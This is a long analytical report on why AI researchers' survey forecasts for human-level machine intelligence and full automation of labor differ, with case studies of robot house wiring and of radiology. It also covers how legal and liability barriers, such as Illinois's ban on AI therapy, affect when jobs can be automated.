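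### Small tasks and physical work

"Task" may also suggest something short and well specified, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. The researchers gave 33 of the 39 tasks on the survey's list at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years. Anyone who took "every task" to mean every short, well-specified task would give an early date for HLMI.

The best evidence for this reading comes from the respondents' own profession. Grace and colleagues report that researchers gave even odds that within 19 years, by 2042, AI could take a one-sentence research question, run the study and write a paper good enough for a leading machine learning conference. Yet they expected full automation of the AI researcher's job only after 2050, later than HLMI itself. Writing papers is a large part of that job, but the respondents know from their own work that somebody also has to choose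 the question, notice that a project is failing and decide what the group does next year. They also gave the date for AI researchers before naming a job they thought would be automated last, so naming one can't have caused the later date.

A narrow reading of "task" therefore explains how researchers can expect one job to be automated later than "every task". By itself, it explains only the gap between HLMI and the automation of a demanding job, which was ten years in the 2016 medians. It doesn't explain the further 40 years until FAOL.

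Physical work explains less of the difference. The researchers did not give physical tasks the latest dates, as we would expect if the word "occupation" had made them think of manual work. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, sooner than it could write the machine learning paper or prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals (22 years). They expected truck driving sooner still. They gave surgery a late date, but still expected it before AI research.

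The jobs they named as likely to be among the last support the same conclusion. After computing, science and health care, the most common categories were management, with 49 answers, and arts, entertainment and media, with 39. Construction and repair did not make the top five. If the HLMI group forgot about physical work, reminding them should delay their date to roughly when machines can do the last remaining physical job. Going by the answers about surgery, that is still sooner than the date for AI researchers. Some physical job might be harder than surgery, but few respondents seem to have had one in mind.

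### Adoption, and reluctance to hand over decisions

Professional forecasting researchers sometimes take FAOL to require adoption, contrary to the survey's instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for example, describes it as a milestone "which requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Respondents, who needed an estimated 16 minutes for the whole survey, could easily have made the same mistake.

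Their answers about single jobs don't look like forecasts of adoption, though. Truck driving got one of the earlier dates, even though replacing a national fleet of trucks takes a long time. The latest date of the four went to AI researcher, a job that AI companies could automate almost at once, without needing a license or having to persuade customers. The 2016 median for FAOL was also ten years earlier than the median for AI researcher. If the misreading had begun only at the last question, where the phrase "full automation of labor" appears, FAOL should have come well after that job, because its date would include years of adoption that the job's date did not.

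The misreading could shift one person's answer without limit, since adoption might take a century. But to explain the 20-year answers, about two-thirds of the group would have had to misread the question, even if all of them then answered zero. A smaller number probably did, which would explain part of the gap.

Some respondents may also resist the idea behind the question. "All occupations" includes chief executives, generals and heads of government, so FAOL means machines could make every important decision better than people. Respondents who think of AI as a tool under human control may give a distant date to avoid considering that possibility.

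If many researchers refused to consider FAOL, many answers should be zero. In the fixed-years version, at least 15% of the FAOL group gave a zero chance within 50 years. But the median answer was a 10% chance, so fewer than half answered zero. The group's mean was 24.7%. Even if nearly half had answered zero, the mean for the rest would be just under 50%, still below the 54.6% that the HLMI group gave for a period ten years shorter. Leaving out everyone who refused to consider FAOL would therefore not eliminate the difference.

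"Every task" also covers the same decisions, so reluctance can explain the difference between the groups only if respondents read "task" narrowly. These researchers were also willing to consider alarming outcomes. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to advanced AI leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction. An answer of zero for FAOL may therefore be the respondent's actual estimate.

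### One unstable opinion or two different questions

If the two questions are framings of one question, as Adamczewski thinks, then researchers have no settled opinion about when machines will outperform people. Several results support this. Only 7.6% of respondents told Grace and colleagues that they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI or something similar would arrive. Only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date, although the middle 70% of answers for the chance of HLMI within 20 years ranged from 4% to 75%. Asking for probabilities instead of years also doubles the predicted wait for HLMI, even though the event is certainly the same in both versions.

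The other view is that both groups answered sensibly but pictured different things. The HLMI group dated machines that can do any well-defined piece of work, and the FAOL group dated machines that can hold down any job. The date for AI researchers was later than the date for machine learning papers, which fits this view well. A weakness of this view is that the HLMI group must have answered an easier question than the one they were shown.

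The gap appeared in all three surveys, which rules out chance. But this doesn't show which view is right, because a misleading question would mislead people in the same direction every time.

The two views are compatible, and the evidence favors a mixture. A job is more than the short tasks in it, which probably accounts for a smaller part of the gap. The larger part seems to be a framing effect, in which the FAOL question made its group think about the hardest case. This casts less doubt on the FAOL answer than on the other, because a forecast about every task or job ought to consider the hardest one. The FAOL group may have followed its definition more faithfully and still have misjudged how long the hardest job will take to automate, especially if one general system would do that job along with the rest.

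### Experiments that would settle it

A few changes to the survey would distinguish between most of these explanations. Each row of the table describes one change, which AI Impacts could make for a random half of respondents.

| Explanation | Change to the survey | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption to science | Tell the FAOL group to assume that science continues undisrupted | FAOL moves much earlier |
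| Thinking about the hardest job | Remove the questions about jobs before FAOL, and put them before HLMI | FAOL moves earlier and HLMI later |
| Narrow tasks | State that running a whole job counts as a task | HLMI moves later |
| Physical work | Add "including physical work" to both definitions | HLMI moves later and FAOL stays put |
| Adoption | Ask for two dates, one for when machines could do all jobs and one for when they will | The date for "could" is much earlier than today's FAOL date |
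| Reluctance to hand over decisions | Leave executives, judges and political leaders out of "all occupations" | FAOL moves much earlier |

Testing the change for the hardest job needs four groups rather than two, so that each question appears both with and without the questions about jobs before it. Otherwise an effect of those earlier questions would look like an effect of the word "occupation". The samples needn't be huge, since the gap was already plain in the small sample of 2016.

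Asking the same people both questions, in random order, would test the larger dispute. Respondents who regard the milestones as one event should give matching dates, and those dates should depend on which question came first. Respondents who regard them as different should give dates far apart in either order, and should be able to name something machines could not yet do in the years between. Researchers could also show people who put FAOL later a note that, under the survey's definition, an occupation is itself a task. Those who then move HLMI later had read "task" too narrowly, and those who move FAOL earlier had probably never compared the two milestones.

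Grace and colleagues have put the anonymized answers online, so anyone could test some explanations without a new survey, for example by counting how many people contradicted themselves by giving an earlier date for FAOL than for the job they had just named as one of the last to be automated. A high count would support the explanation that the researchers' opinions are unstable. Another check is to compare the FAOL dates of people who named a physical job with those of people who named a desk job. If physical work explains the gap, the first group's dates should be clearly later.

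## House wiring: physical work

HLMI and FAOL both include all physical work, which many other forecasts of advanced AI leave out. The researchers who answered the 2023 survey didn't expect physical work to be automated last. One task in the survey was physically installing the wiring in a new home, and Grace and colleagues report a 50% chance that AI will be able to do it by 2040.

### An electrician's job in parts

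Wiring a new house is one of an electrician's simpler jobs, because the walls are open, the drawings are recent, nothing is live and nobody has moved in. Electricians also do harder work, such as finding a fault in an old house where the wiring is behind plaster and nobody recorded it. The survey's test for single tasks also has no condition on cost, unlike HLMI and FAOL. So if the 2040 estimate for wiring a house is right, the whole occupation should become automatable later.

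| Part of the job | What a computer could do alone | What needs a body |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Read the drawings, calculate loads, lay out circuits, order materials | Check that the builder followed the drawings |
| Diagnosis | Work out the likely fault from symptoms and readings | Open the boxes and take the readings |
| Moving through the building | Very little | Carry tools up ladders, cross joists, crawl into lofts |
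| Pulling cable | Choose the route | Drill the studs, feed the cable through and fasten it undamaged |
| Connecting | Specify which wire goes where | Strip, bend and tighten wires in a crowded box |
| Testing | Interpret the results | Attach the meter and trip the breakers |
| Signing off | Fill in the certificate | Look over the finished work |

A computer could take over nearly all the planning and paperwork, and the reasoning part of diagnosis and testing. But the whole job has to wait for its slowest part, so better planning software doesn't bring the date forward at all. (Many places also require a licensed person to sign off, which is a legal obstacle rather than a physical one.)

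Software could still change the trade by letting beginners do work that now takes years of training. A beginner might wear a helmet camera while an AI checks each connection and shows them which wire comes next. This wouldn't count toward either milestone, because the AI would still need a person to do the wiring.

### A milestone for desk work

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects predictions from AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI). LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

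- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

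The definition could be met with every electrician still employed. It excludes electricians because their work is primarily physical, and that leaves out even the load calculations a computer could do. It includes estimators who price wiring jobs from a desk, but not their site visits. An AI can also fail at a tenth of the desk work and cost five times an estimator's salary and still meet the definition, though few employers would replace anyone on those terms.

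The median years look close to the survey's 2047 for HLMI, which invites the conclusion that physical work makes almost no difference. That comparison is wrong. LEAP's milestone is easier than HLMI in nearly every respect, so the same forecaster should give it an earlier date. (It is stricter in one way, since HLMI doesn't specify which workers the machine has to beat.)

LEAP's median years also apply only if the milestone arrives before 2100. To remove that condition, multiply by the chance that it does:

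P(by year t) = 0.8 × P(by year t, if before 2100)

This gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between the last two gives a 50% chance by about 2057, ten years after the date for HLMI. The figure is rough because multiplying one group median by another doesn't give exactly the median of the combined forecasts.

Other differences may explain why the easier milestone has the later date. Panelists forecast the year when most of them would agree that AGI exists, which could come well after the system itself. They also had to allow for wars and bans on research, whereas the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues undisturbed. The panelists were also a different group of people, answering two and a half years later. The gap between the two dates therefore doesn't show how many years physical work adds. To measure that, a survey would have to ask similar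 groups about the same milestone with and without physical work.

LEAP's panel may also have been too cautious about computer work. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, with the survey still open, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. If AI keeps taking over desk work this much faster than forecast, physical jobs become more likely to be the last to be automated, whatever researchers expected in 2023.

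### How many jobs are physical

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts jobs by occupation but doesn't label them physical or non-physical, so any estimate of the split depends on how one defines physical work. The table groups the bureau's May 2023 figures, which cover about 152 million jobs.

| Occupations | Jobs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Construction, repair, production, transport, farming, food service, cleaning | 53 million | 35% |
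| Health care support, personal care, protective services | 14 million | 9% |
| Health care practitioners, such as nurses, surgeons and pharmacists | 9 million | 6% |
| All others | 76 million | 50% |

The first group is mainly physical on any reasonable definition, and so is most of the second. The third is mixed, since nurses, for example, lift patients and also update records. Between 35% and 50% of American jobs are therefore mainly physical, and somewhere above 40% is a fair central estimate. That estimate is probably a little low, because the count leaves out the self-employed, including many farmers and tradespeople, and because the last group includes shop workers who spend much of the day on their feet. The share is higher in poorer countries. About a quarter of the world's workers are in agriculture, according to the International Labour Organization.

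LEAP's milestone thus leaves out about two-fifths of American jobs. The date of FAOL doesn't depend on the size of that share, though. The Bureau counts roughly 700,000 electricians, less than half a percent of the total, but FAOL can't happen until machines can do their job.

### Robots in late 2026

Robots can now cross a room reliably, at least in simulation. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put general-purpose language models in control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times, kept the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. A building site is harder to cross than a tidy room, though, and the tests did not include climbing a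 ladder.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But no model finished with a single item of laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts across all the models only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack. A score of 61 doesn't mean that the robot could do 61% of the work in a house. The laundry failure is more worrying for electrical work, because cable also bends, twists and springs back.

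Real robots have recently become better at handling soft objects. The robotics company XDOF tests AI models on 16 tasks with a pair of robot arms, repeating each task 30 times. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, the average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model was the first to tie a knot in a rope and the first to spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts. This is progress toward pulling cable, but the arms work at fixed stations, and a robot electrician would have to handle cable overhead and feed it through a hole in a joist.

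The closest result to connecting wires is for a light bulb. In humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a humanoid with dexterous hands unscrewed a bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. Screwing a bulb in is harder because the threads have to line up first. Robot arms with simple grippers did much better at precise insertion, scoring 89.6%. Robots may therefore manage push-fit connectors long before they can handle the screws and bent wires in an ordinary junction box.

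The successor to that model has done a real factory job. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced it on November 10 as Google DeepMind's most capable model for turning what a robot sees and is told into movement. In the trial, Apollo 2 humanoids picked loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, with a 96% success rate (Gasgoo, *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate*, 2026). 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or the speed of the line. The number of attempts matters because a 96% rate over 25 attempts would be much weaker evidence than the same rate over 25,000.

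A robot that got 96% of connections right would be far too unreliable to wire a house. In a house with 200 connections, it would leave eight faults on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of a faultless house would be 0.96²⁰⁰, or about one in 3,500. For a 90% chance of a faultless house, the robot could get only about one connection in 1,900 wrong. It could make more errors at first if it tested its own work and fixed the faults it found, but some bad connections pass a test on the day and overheat months later.

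The Mercedes robots also did one job with familiar parts in a known place, while an electrician's workplace changes every few days. Google named unpredictable conditions as one of the main challenges in robotics, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). A simulated test described in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* suggests why. Language models beat specialized robot software at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse at actions such as opening doors and pouring. One recognized a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it until the testers told it to use the handles, the kind of thing an apprentice electrician already knows on the first day.

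Speed and cost are further obstacles. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, reports that the top language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a benchmark with real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, failures included. That is $230 an hour, excluding the cost of the robot, compared with about $30 an hour for the median American electrician.

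### Would capable AI speed up robotics?

The best evidence that it would is how much robots have improved without new bodies. XDOF's success rates doubled in two months on the same kind of test because a better model was in control. In Google DeepMind's own tests, reported in 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), Gemini Robotics 2.5 raised the success rate for closing a toolbox from 0% with the earlier model to 93%, and for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%. Even cheap hardware can do more than it seemed. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to an inexpensive robot arm and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, with very good results by the fifth attempt.

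AI also helps to develop robots. Gasgoo reports that Google DeepMind used its Gemini 4 Argon model to turn real scenes into simulated training data and to analyze failed attempts. This helps because data from physical robots is slow to collect.

Playground measures progress by the odds that the leading system outscores π0, the best system in its index in October 2024. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. If the recent pace lasted another year, the top system would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks, up from one in ten. At the two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter of them. The faster pace is a weak basis for a forecast because it comes from three months of data, and two model releases eight days apart account for much of the rise.

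It is also unclear how much of that rise comes from AI becoming more capable in general. Among 21 language models, the better coders are usually better at controlling robots, but GPT-6.2 Astra controls robots much better than its coding scores predict. Playground suggests AI companies have started training their models specifically for robots. If so, part of the rise comes from new attention to a neglected problem and may not happen again.

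The projected improvement would not make robots cheaper than electricians either. Playground projects that the cost of a completed task will fall to $12 and the time to three minutes, but only because the robot would fail less often. An hour of computing would still cost about $240. To beat an electrician on price, developers would have to make robots work faster or run them on much cheaper models.

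The robot itself may be the smaller expense. If a robot costs $50,000 and lasts 10,000 working hours, it adds $5 an hour. If dust, rain and falls destroy it after 1,000 hours, it adds $50, which is more than the electrician's wage. (These prices are invented, but they show that durability matters as much as the purchase price.)

People who expect hardware to set its own pace point out that AI can't make a factory go up or a motor wear out ten times faster. The effect of such bottlenecks is easy to calculate. If robotics needs N more years at today's pace, AI speeds up most of the work by a factor a, and a share s of the work can't be sped up, then the time remaining is:

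T = N × (s + (1 − s)/a)

Suppose N is 20 years and AI makes research ten times faster. With no bottleneck, the work takes two years. If a quarter of it can't be sped up, it takes six and a half years, and it would still take five if the rest were instant. So bottlenecks limit the acceleration a great deal, but the wait is still much shorter than 20 years.

Grace and colleagues asked researchers about a more general version of this argument, in which AI does nearly all research and development and makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median estimate was about an even chance that the argument is broadly correct. Yet the median estimates for a dramatic acceleration in global technology were only 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within 30 years. Once HLMI exists, machines can already do all physical work, so these researchers evidently expect other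 delays.

Physical testing is less of a bottleneck than it sounds. To show with 95% confidence that a robot gets fewer than one connection in 1,900 wrong, a company would need about 5,700 attempts without a fault. At XDOF's rate of 480 trials a day on six workstations, that would take about 12 days. Testing every type of connector in every type of wall would take far longer, but a company could shorten the time by buying more workstations.

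Factory capacity matters less to the two milestones than to actual full automation. A few robot electricians would be enough to show that the job can be automated, but building enough for the whole trade would take years more. Production volume still affects feasibility through price, because the first hundred robots would cost far more each than the next million. The survey doesn't specify which price to use, and for a physical job the choice could move the date by years.

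How much of house wiring better software alone could automate depends on what today's robot hands and arms can physically do. One way to find out is to have a skilled electrician wire a house using a remote-controlled robot. Better AI could do any task the electrician can do this way, but tasks the electrician can't do because the robot's fingers are too thick or can't feel a loose screw will require better hardware.

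## Radiologists: work that law and liability reserve for people

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images. Unlike electricians, they do much of their work at a screen, so they seemed likely to be among the first professionals AI would replace. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) quotes him more fully, as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or possibly ten.

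### What happened after 2016

Image-reading software arrived quickly. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa's 2025 article in the magazine Works in Progress, describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By the end of 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized 1,451 AI medical devices, 1,104 of them for radiology, according to the imaging company RT Medical.

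Demand for radiologists grew too. Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* reports that their numbers are rising steadily. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that American programs offered a record 1,478 training posts in diagnostic and interventional radiology in 2026, 5% more than in 2025, but had fewer applicants. Some students may be taking Hinton's warning more seriously than hospitals do, though one year's applications are weak evidence of that. Programs still filled 148 of the 156 diagnostic posts (95%) for doctors straight out of medical school, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2026).

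Full-time radiologists in the United States earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, the third-highest figure of any specialty, according to the survey reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth*. Another survey, which RT Medical summarizes, gives $610,000, up 6.6% in a year when doctors' pay as a whole rose 2%. According to Mousa, radiologists' average pay rose 48% from 2015 to 2025, but US consumer prices rose by roughly 36% over those years, so the real increase was only about 9%.

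These figures show that Hinton's advice was bad, though they don't rule out an effect of AI on radiologists' jobs, because an aging population accounts for some of the demand. Becoming a radiologist in the United States takes about nine years from the start of medical school. If schools had stopped training radiologists in 2016, no new ones would have entered the workforce from about the time of the present shortage, which the American College of Radiology calls a "crisis".

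### How software gets permission to read a scan

The FDA clears each product for a stated use, so one cleared to find lung nodules on a chest CT isn't cleared to find broken ribs in the same image. Most models look for one finding in one type of scan, according to Mousa, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens to cover even a modest part of a day's work. About 60% of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which together account for only a minority of scans.

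Software that assists a doctor is easy to bring to market, because its maker only has to show that it performs as well as a product already on sale. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of 1,430 AI devices, or 96%, went through the FDA's streamlined process. The FDA asks for much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor, because a hidden fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. That evidence includes proof that the software will reject images it can't handle.

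IDx-DR, one of the few products to meet that standard, checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. It is only for adults who haven't already been diagnosed with the condition, and it refers them to a specialist if glare or poor focus spoils the photographs. Eye specialists interpret retinal photographs, so IDx-DR took no work away from radiologists.

With assistive software, a licensed doctor must still read the scan and sign the report, which limits how much time a hospital can save, however accurate the software is. Some tools add work. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, points out that radiologists have to check every detection to find the false ones.

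A doctor's signature may also protect patients less than it seems to. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, breast-screening specialists who saw computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without prompts found 68%. Many of those who saw prompts apparently assumed that a film without one was clear.

Malpractice insurance also gives hospitals a reason to keep radiologists. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and Mousa reports that insurers' contracts now often cover only interpretations that a licensed doctor has reviewed. A hospital that let software sign reports could have to pay for the software's mistakes itself.

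A low error rate may not be enough to change insurers' minds. Suppose a group of radiologists and a computer program each misread, on average, 1% of 10,000 scans. If the radiologists' mistakes are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 errors and will almost always see between 70 and 130. But suppose all the program's mistakes come from a single fault, which has a 1% chance of being present and would make the program misread every scan. The average is still 100 errors, but the insurer faces a 1% chance of 10,000 at once. Real software falls between these extremes, so it could be safer than radiologists on average and still be harder to insure. The maker of IDx-DR dealt with this by promising to reimburse clinics for damage from wrong results, as long as they had followed the FDA's conditions.

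Hospitals also need someone to pay for the software. Reimbursement determines which imaging AI comes into wide use, according to the industry analysis in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026). For example, in 2001 Medicare, the US government's insurance program mainly for older people, began paying for computer-aided detection in breast screening, and radiologists received $7 more per mammogram if they used it. By 2010 they used it on about 74% of mammograms. Yet Mousa reports that in a study of 430,000 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002, the seven clinics that adopted the software carried out 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. The amount of use is therefore poor evidence of whether imaging software works, including autonomous software, which is little used.

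### What the software can't yet do

Some obstacles would remain even without these rules. A model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a new hospital, according to Mousa, partly because hospitals use different equipment. Among the models whose makers reported the number of test sites in 2024, 38% had been tested on data from only one hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that misidentifies surgical staples as bleeding. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that a team at MIT found registered prospective trials, which recruit patients and then follow what happens to them, for only 0.3% of cleared radiology tools.

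Much of this evidence concerns narrow models, and general-purpose AI has improved a great deal since. Some hospital executives think the technology is already good enough. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says they could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI now, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an opinion piece that disagrees with him. David Lubarsky, who runs a hospital network north of the city, makes a narrower claim in Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, saying that AI correctly reads 99.97% of essentially negative scans in low-risk patients. That figure covers only scans with nothing wrong, so a program that called every scan normal would score 100%. Before letting software work alone, a hospital would also need to know how often it misses disease.

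Reading images is also a smaller part of the job than outsiders might expect. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, which Mousa cites, found that they spent only 36% of their time on it. They spent the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors and sometimes patients, teaching, and deciding how to scan each patient. Radiologists who work from home probably spend much more of their time on images.

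An AI that read images perfectly would still leave nearly two-thirds of those hospital radiologists' work undone, so automating an occupation's best-known task is very different from automating the occupation. The other tasks may not be harder for AI, though. A language model might already be good at choosing a scanning protocol or answering a surgeon's question about a report.

### Cheaper reading and more scans

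Radiologists can also stay busy because doctors order more scans when scans become quicker or cheaper. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images. Mousa reports that at Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT within a year, and nobody lost a job. Across the United States, the number of scans per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, though faster scanners also contributed to the increase.

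If machines take over part of radiologists' work and a share s is left for people, the number of scans has to rise to 1/s times its old level to keep every radiologist fully employed. This assumes that the remaining work grows in proportion to the number of scans. If software did all the reading in the 2012 study, s would be 0.64 and scans would have to rise by 56%, slightly less than they did between 2000 and 2008. If only a tenth of the work were left, scans would have to rise tenfold. Growing demand can therefore make up for the loss of one task, but probably not for the loss of nearly all of them.

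More scans also require more technologists to operate the machines. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than a labor market its size would normally have, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026).

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

An AI system can now do well at diagnosing a case and choosing which tests to order, a much larger task than reading one scan. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system in which several simulated doctors propose diagnoses and debate which test to order next. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for general physicians who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

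The system had to decide what to ask, which tests were worth their cost and when to stop, so the result weakens the argument that AI can do only isolated pieces of a doctor's job. But TechCrunch objected, as 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, that specialists or teams of doctors normally handle cases this hard. Beating people who don't usually do that work does not show that a machine can automate an occupation.

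The study provides even less evidence about radiology, because test results in the simulation arrived as text. When the system ordered a scan, it got a description of the findings, which a radiologist would normally provide. The system also did not have to examine anyone, get consent or deal with a treatment that failed. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study of real patients.

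### Illinois's ban on AI therapists

Better evidence could remove many of the barriers in radiology, but some laws reserve work for people however well machines perform. Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, enacted in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records, but not to make therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect emotions. AI may draft treatment plans only if a therapist reviews and approves them. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

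Legislators were responding partly to news reports of chatbots that had given harmful advice, according to Silverboard and Santana (2025), in *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy*. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) lists "protecting the jobs" of the state's qualified providers as another of the law's aims.

The act makes no exception for a machine that proves better than a therapist. It does exempt religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. People in Illinois might therefore discuss their problems with a general-purpose chatbot instead, and therapists could lose clients even while automated therapy remains illegal.

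### Applying the definitions

HLMI and FAOL are defined by what machines could do, so a law against using a machine doesn't affect whether either has been reached. If a company built a machine that did therapy better and more cheaply than people, therapy would count as fully automatable, but therapists in Illinois would keep their jobs for as long as the state's ban on AI therapy stood.

| Obstacle | Can it delay FAOL? | Can it delay actual full automation? |
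|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy at new hospitals | Yes | Yes |
| Work other than reading scans | Yes | Yes |
| FDA clearance for narrow uses | No | Yes |
| A doctor's signature | Only if signing counts as a task | Yes |
| Malpractice exclusions | Only if insurance counts as a cost | Yes |
| No payment for autonomous software | No | Yes |
| A legal ban | No | Yes |
| Growing demand for scans | No | Only until machines can meet it |

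Laws also differ between places, so the formula for the date of actual full automation, max (fᵢ + lᵢ), needs a separate lag lᵢⱼ for each jurisdiction j. On a strict reading, a permanent ban in Illinois alone would prevent actual full automation, even if every other place had automated therapy.

The survey's wording is unclear in three places, one of which is the human-advantage exclusion. Its example is being accepted on a jury, which depends on law as well as attitudes, so a respondent could also treat a therapist's license as a human advantage. Respondents who do will ignore the license because of the exclusion, and the rest will ignore it because the survey asks about feasibility, so the ban itself doesn't delay FAOL either way.

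The choice can still change how much work a machine has to match. If the respondent ignores everything Illinois reserves for license holders, a therapist's job shrinks to little more than scheduling and paperwork, which is far too easy to automate. It makes more sense to ignore only the license requirement and count the conversations with clients as part of the job, but the definition doesn't say so.

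A machine might write the same report as a radiologist, but only the radiologist's signature makes it legally valid. If issuing a valid report counts as a task, even HLMI can't be reached until the law changes. That would defeat the purpose of asking about feasibility, so it's better to treat the signature as a legal status rather than a task.

The condition on cost is harder to settle. Compensating patients harmed by a machine is part of the cost of using it, and a fair comparison should include such compensation for both machines and doctors. But an insurer may also charge more, or refuse cover, because courts haven't decided who is liable. If respondents include that extra charge, the law can delay FAOL by making machines more expensive to use.

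### Whether the rules would give way

Some people expect such rules to collapse once machines are plainly safer than people. Every patient a doctor misdiagnosed but a machine would have diagnosed correctly would then be an argument against the rules, and hospitals that ignored safer software might be sued. Shortages add to the pressure, because patients may face a long wait if a machine can't read their scans. Some American hospitals and imaging centers have had backlogs of more than a month, according to Chicago Booth Review. The FDA already has a route for autonomous software, and the maker of IDx-DR found a way to cover the liability.

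The weak point in this argument is the word "plainly". Software that isn't allowed to work alone can't build up a record of working alone, so the rules prevent people from gathering some of the evidence that would justify changing them. Trials and experience abroad can supply that evidence, but slowly, and officials can be slow to act on it. Medicare kept paying extra for computer-aided mammograms until 2018, although the data showing no benefit in those seven clinics dated from 2002 and earlier.

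Evidence of safety is an even weaker argument against a law meant partly to protect jobs. A machine that did therapy better than people would threaten therapists more than a bad one does, so proof of its quality could strengthen their opposition. The Illinois act passed almost unanimously. In a press release from the state's licensing department, IDFPR (2025), the Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers called it a win for "professional integrity". Other states are moving in the same direction, and Orrick's *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025) compares the act with recent efforts in Utah and Colorado.

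Rules that depend on evidence will therefore probably loosen one use at a time, perhaps starting with routine scans of low-risk patients. Outright bans may last much longer, because repealing them takes a political majority as well as better technology.

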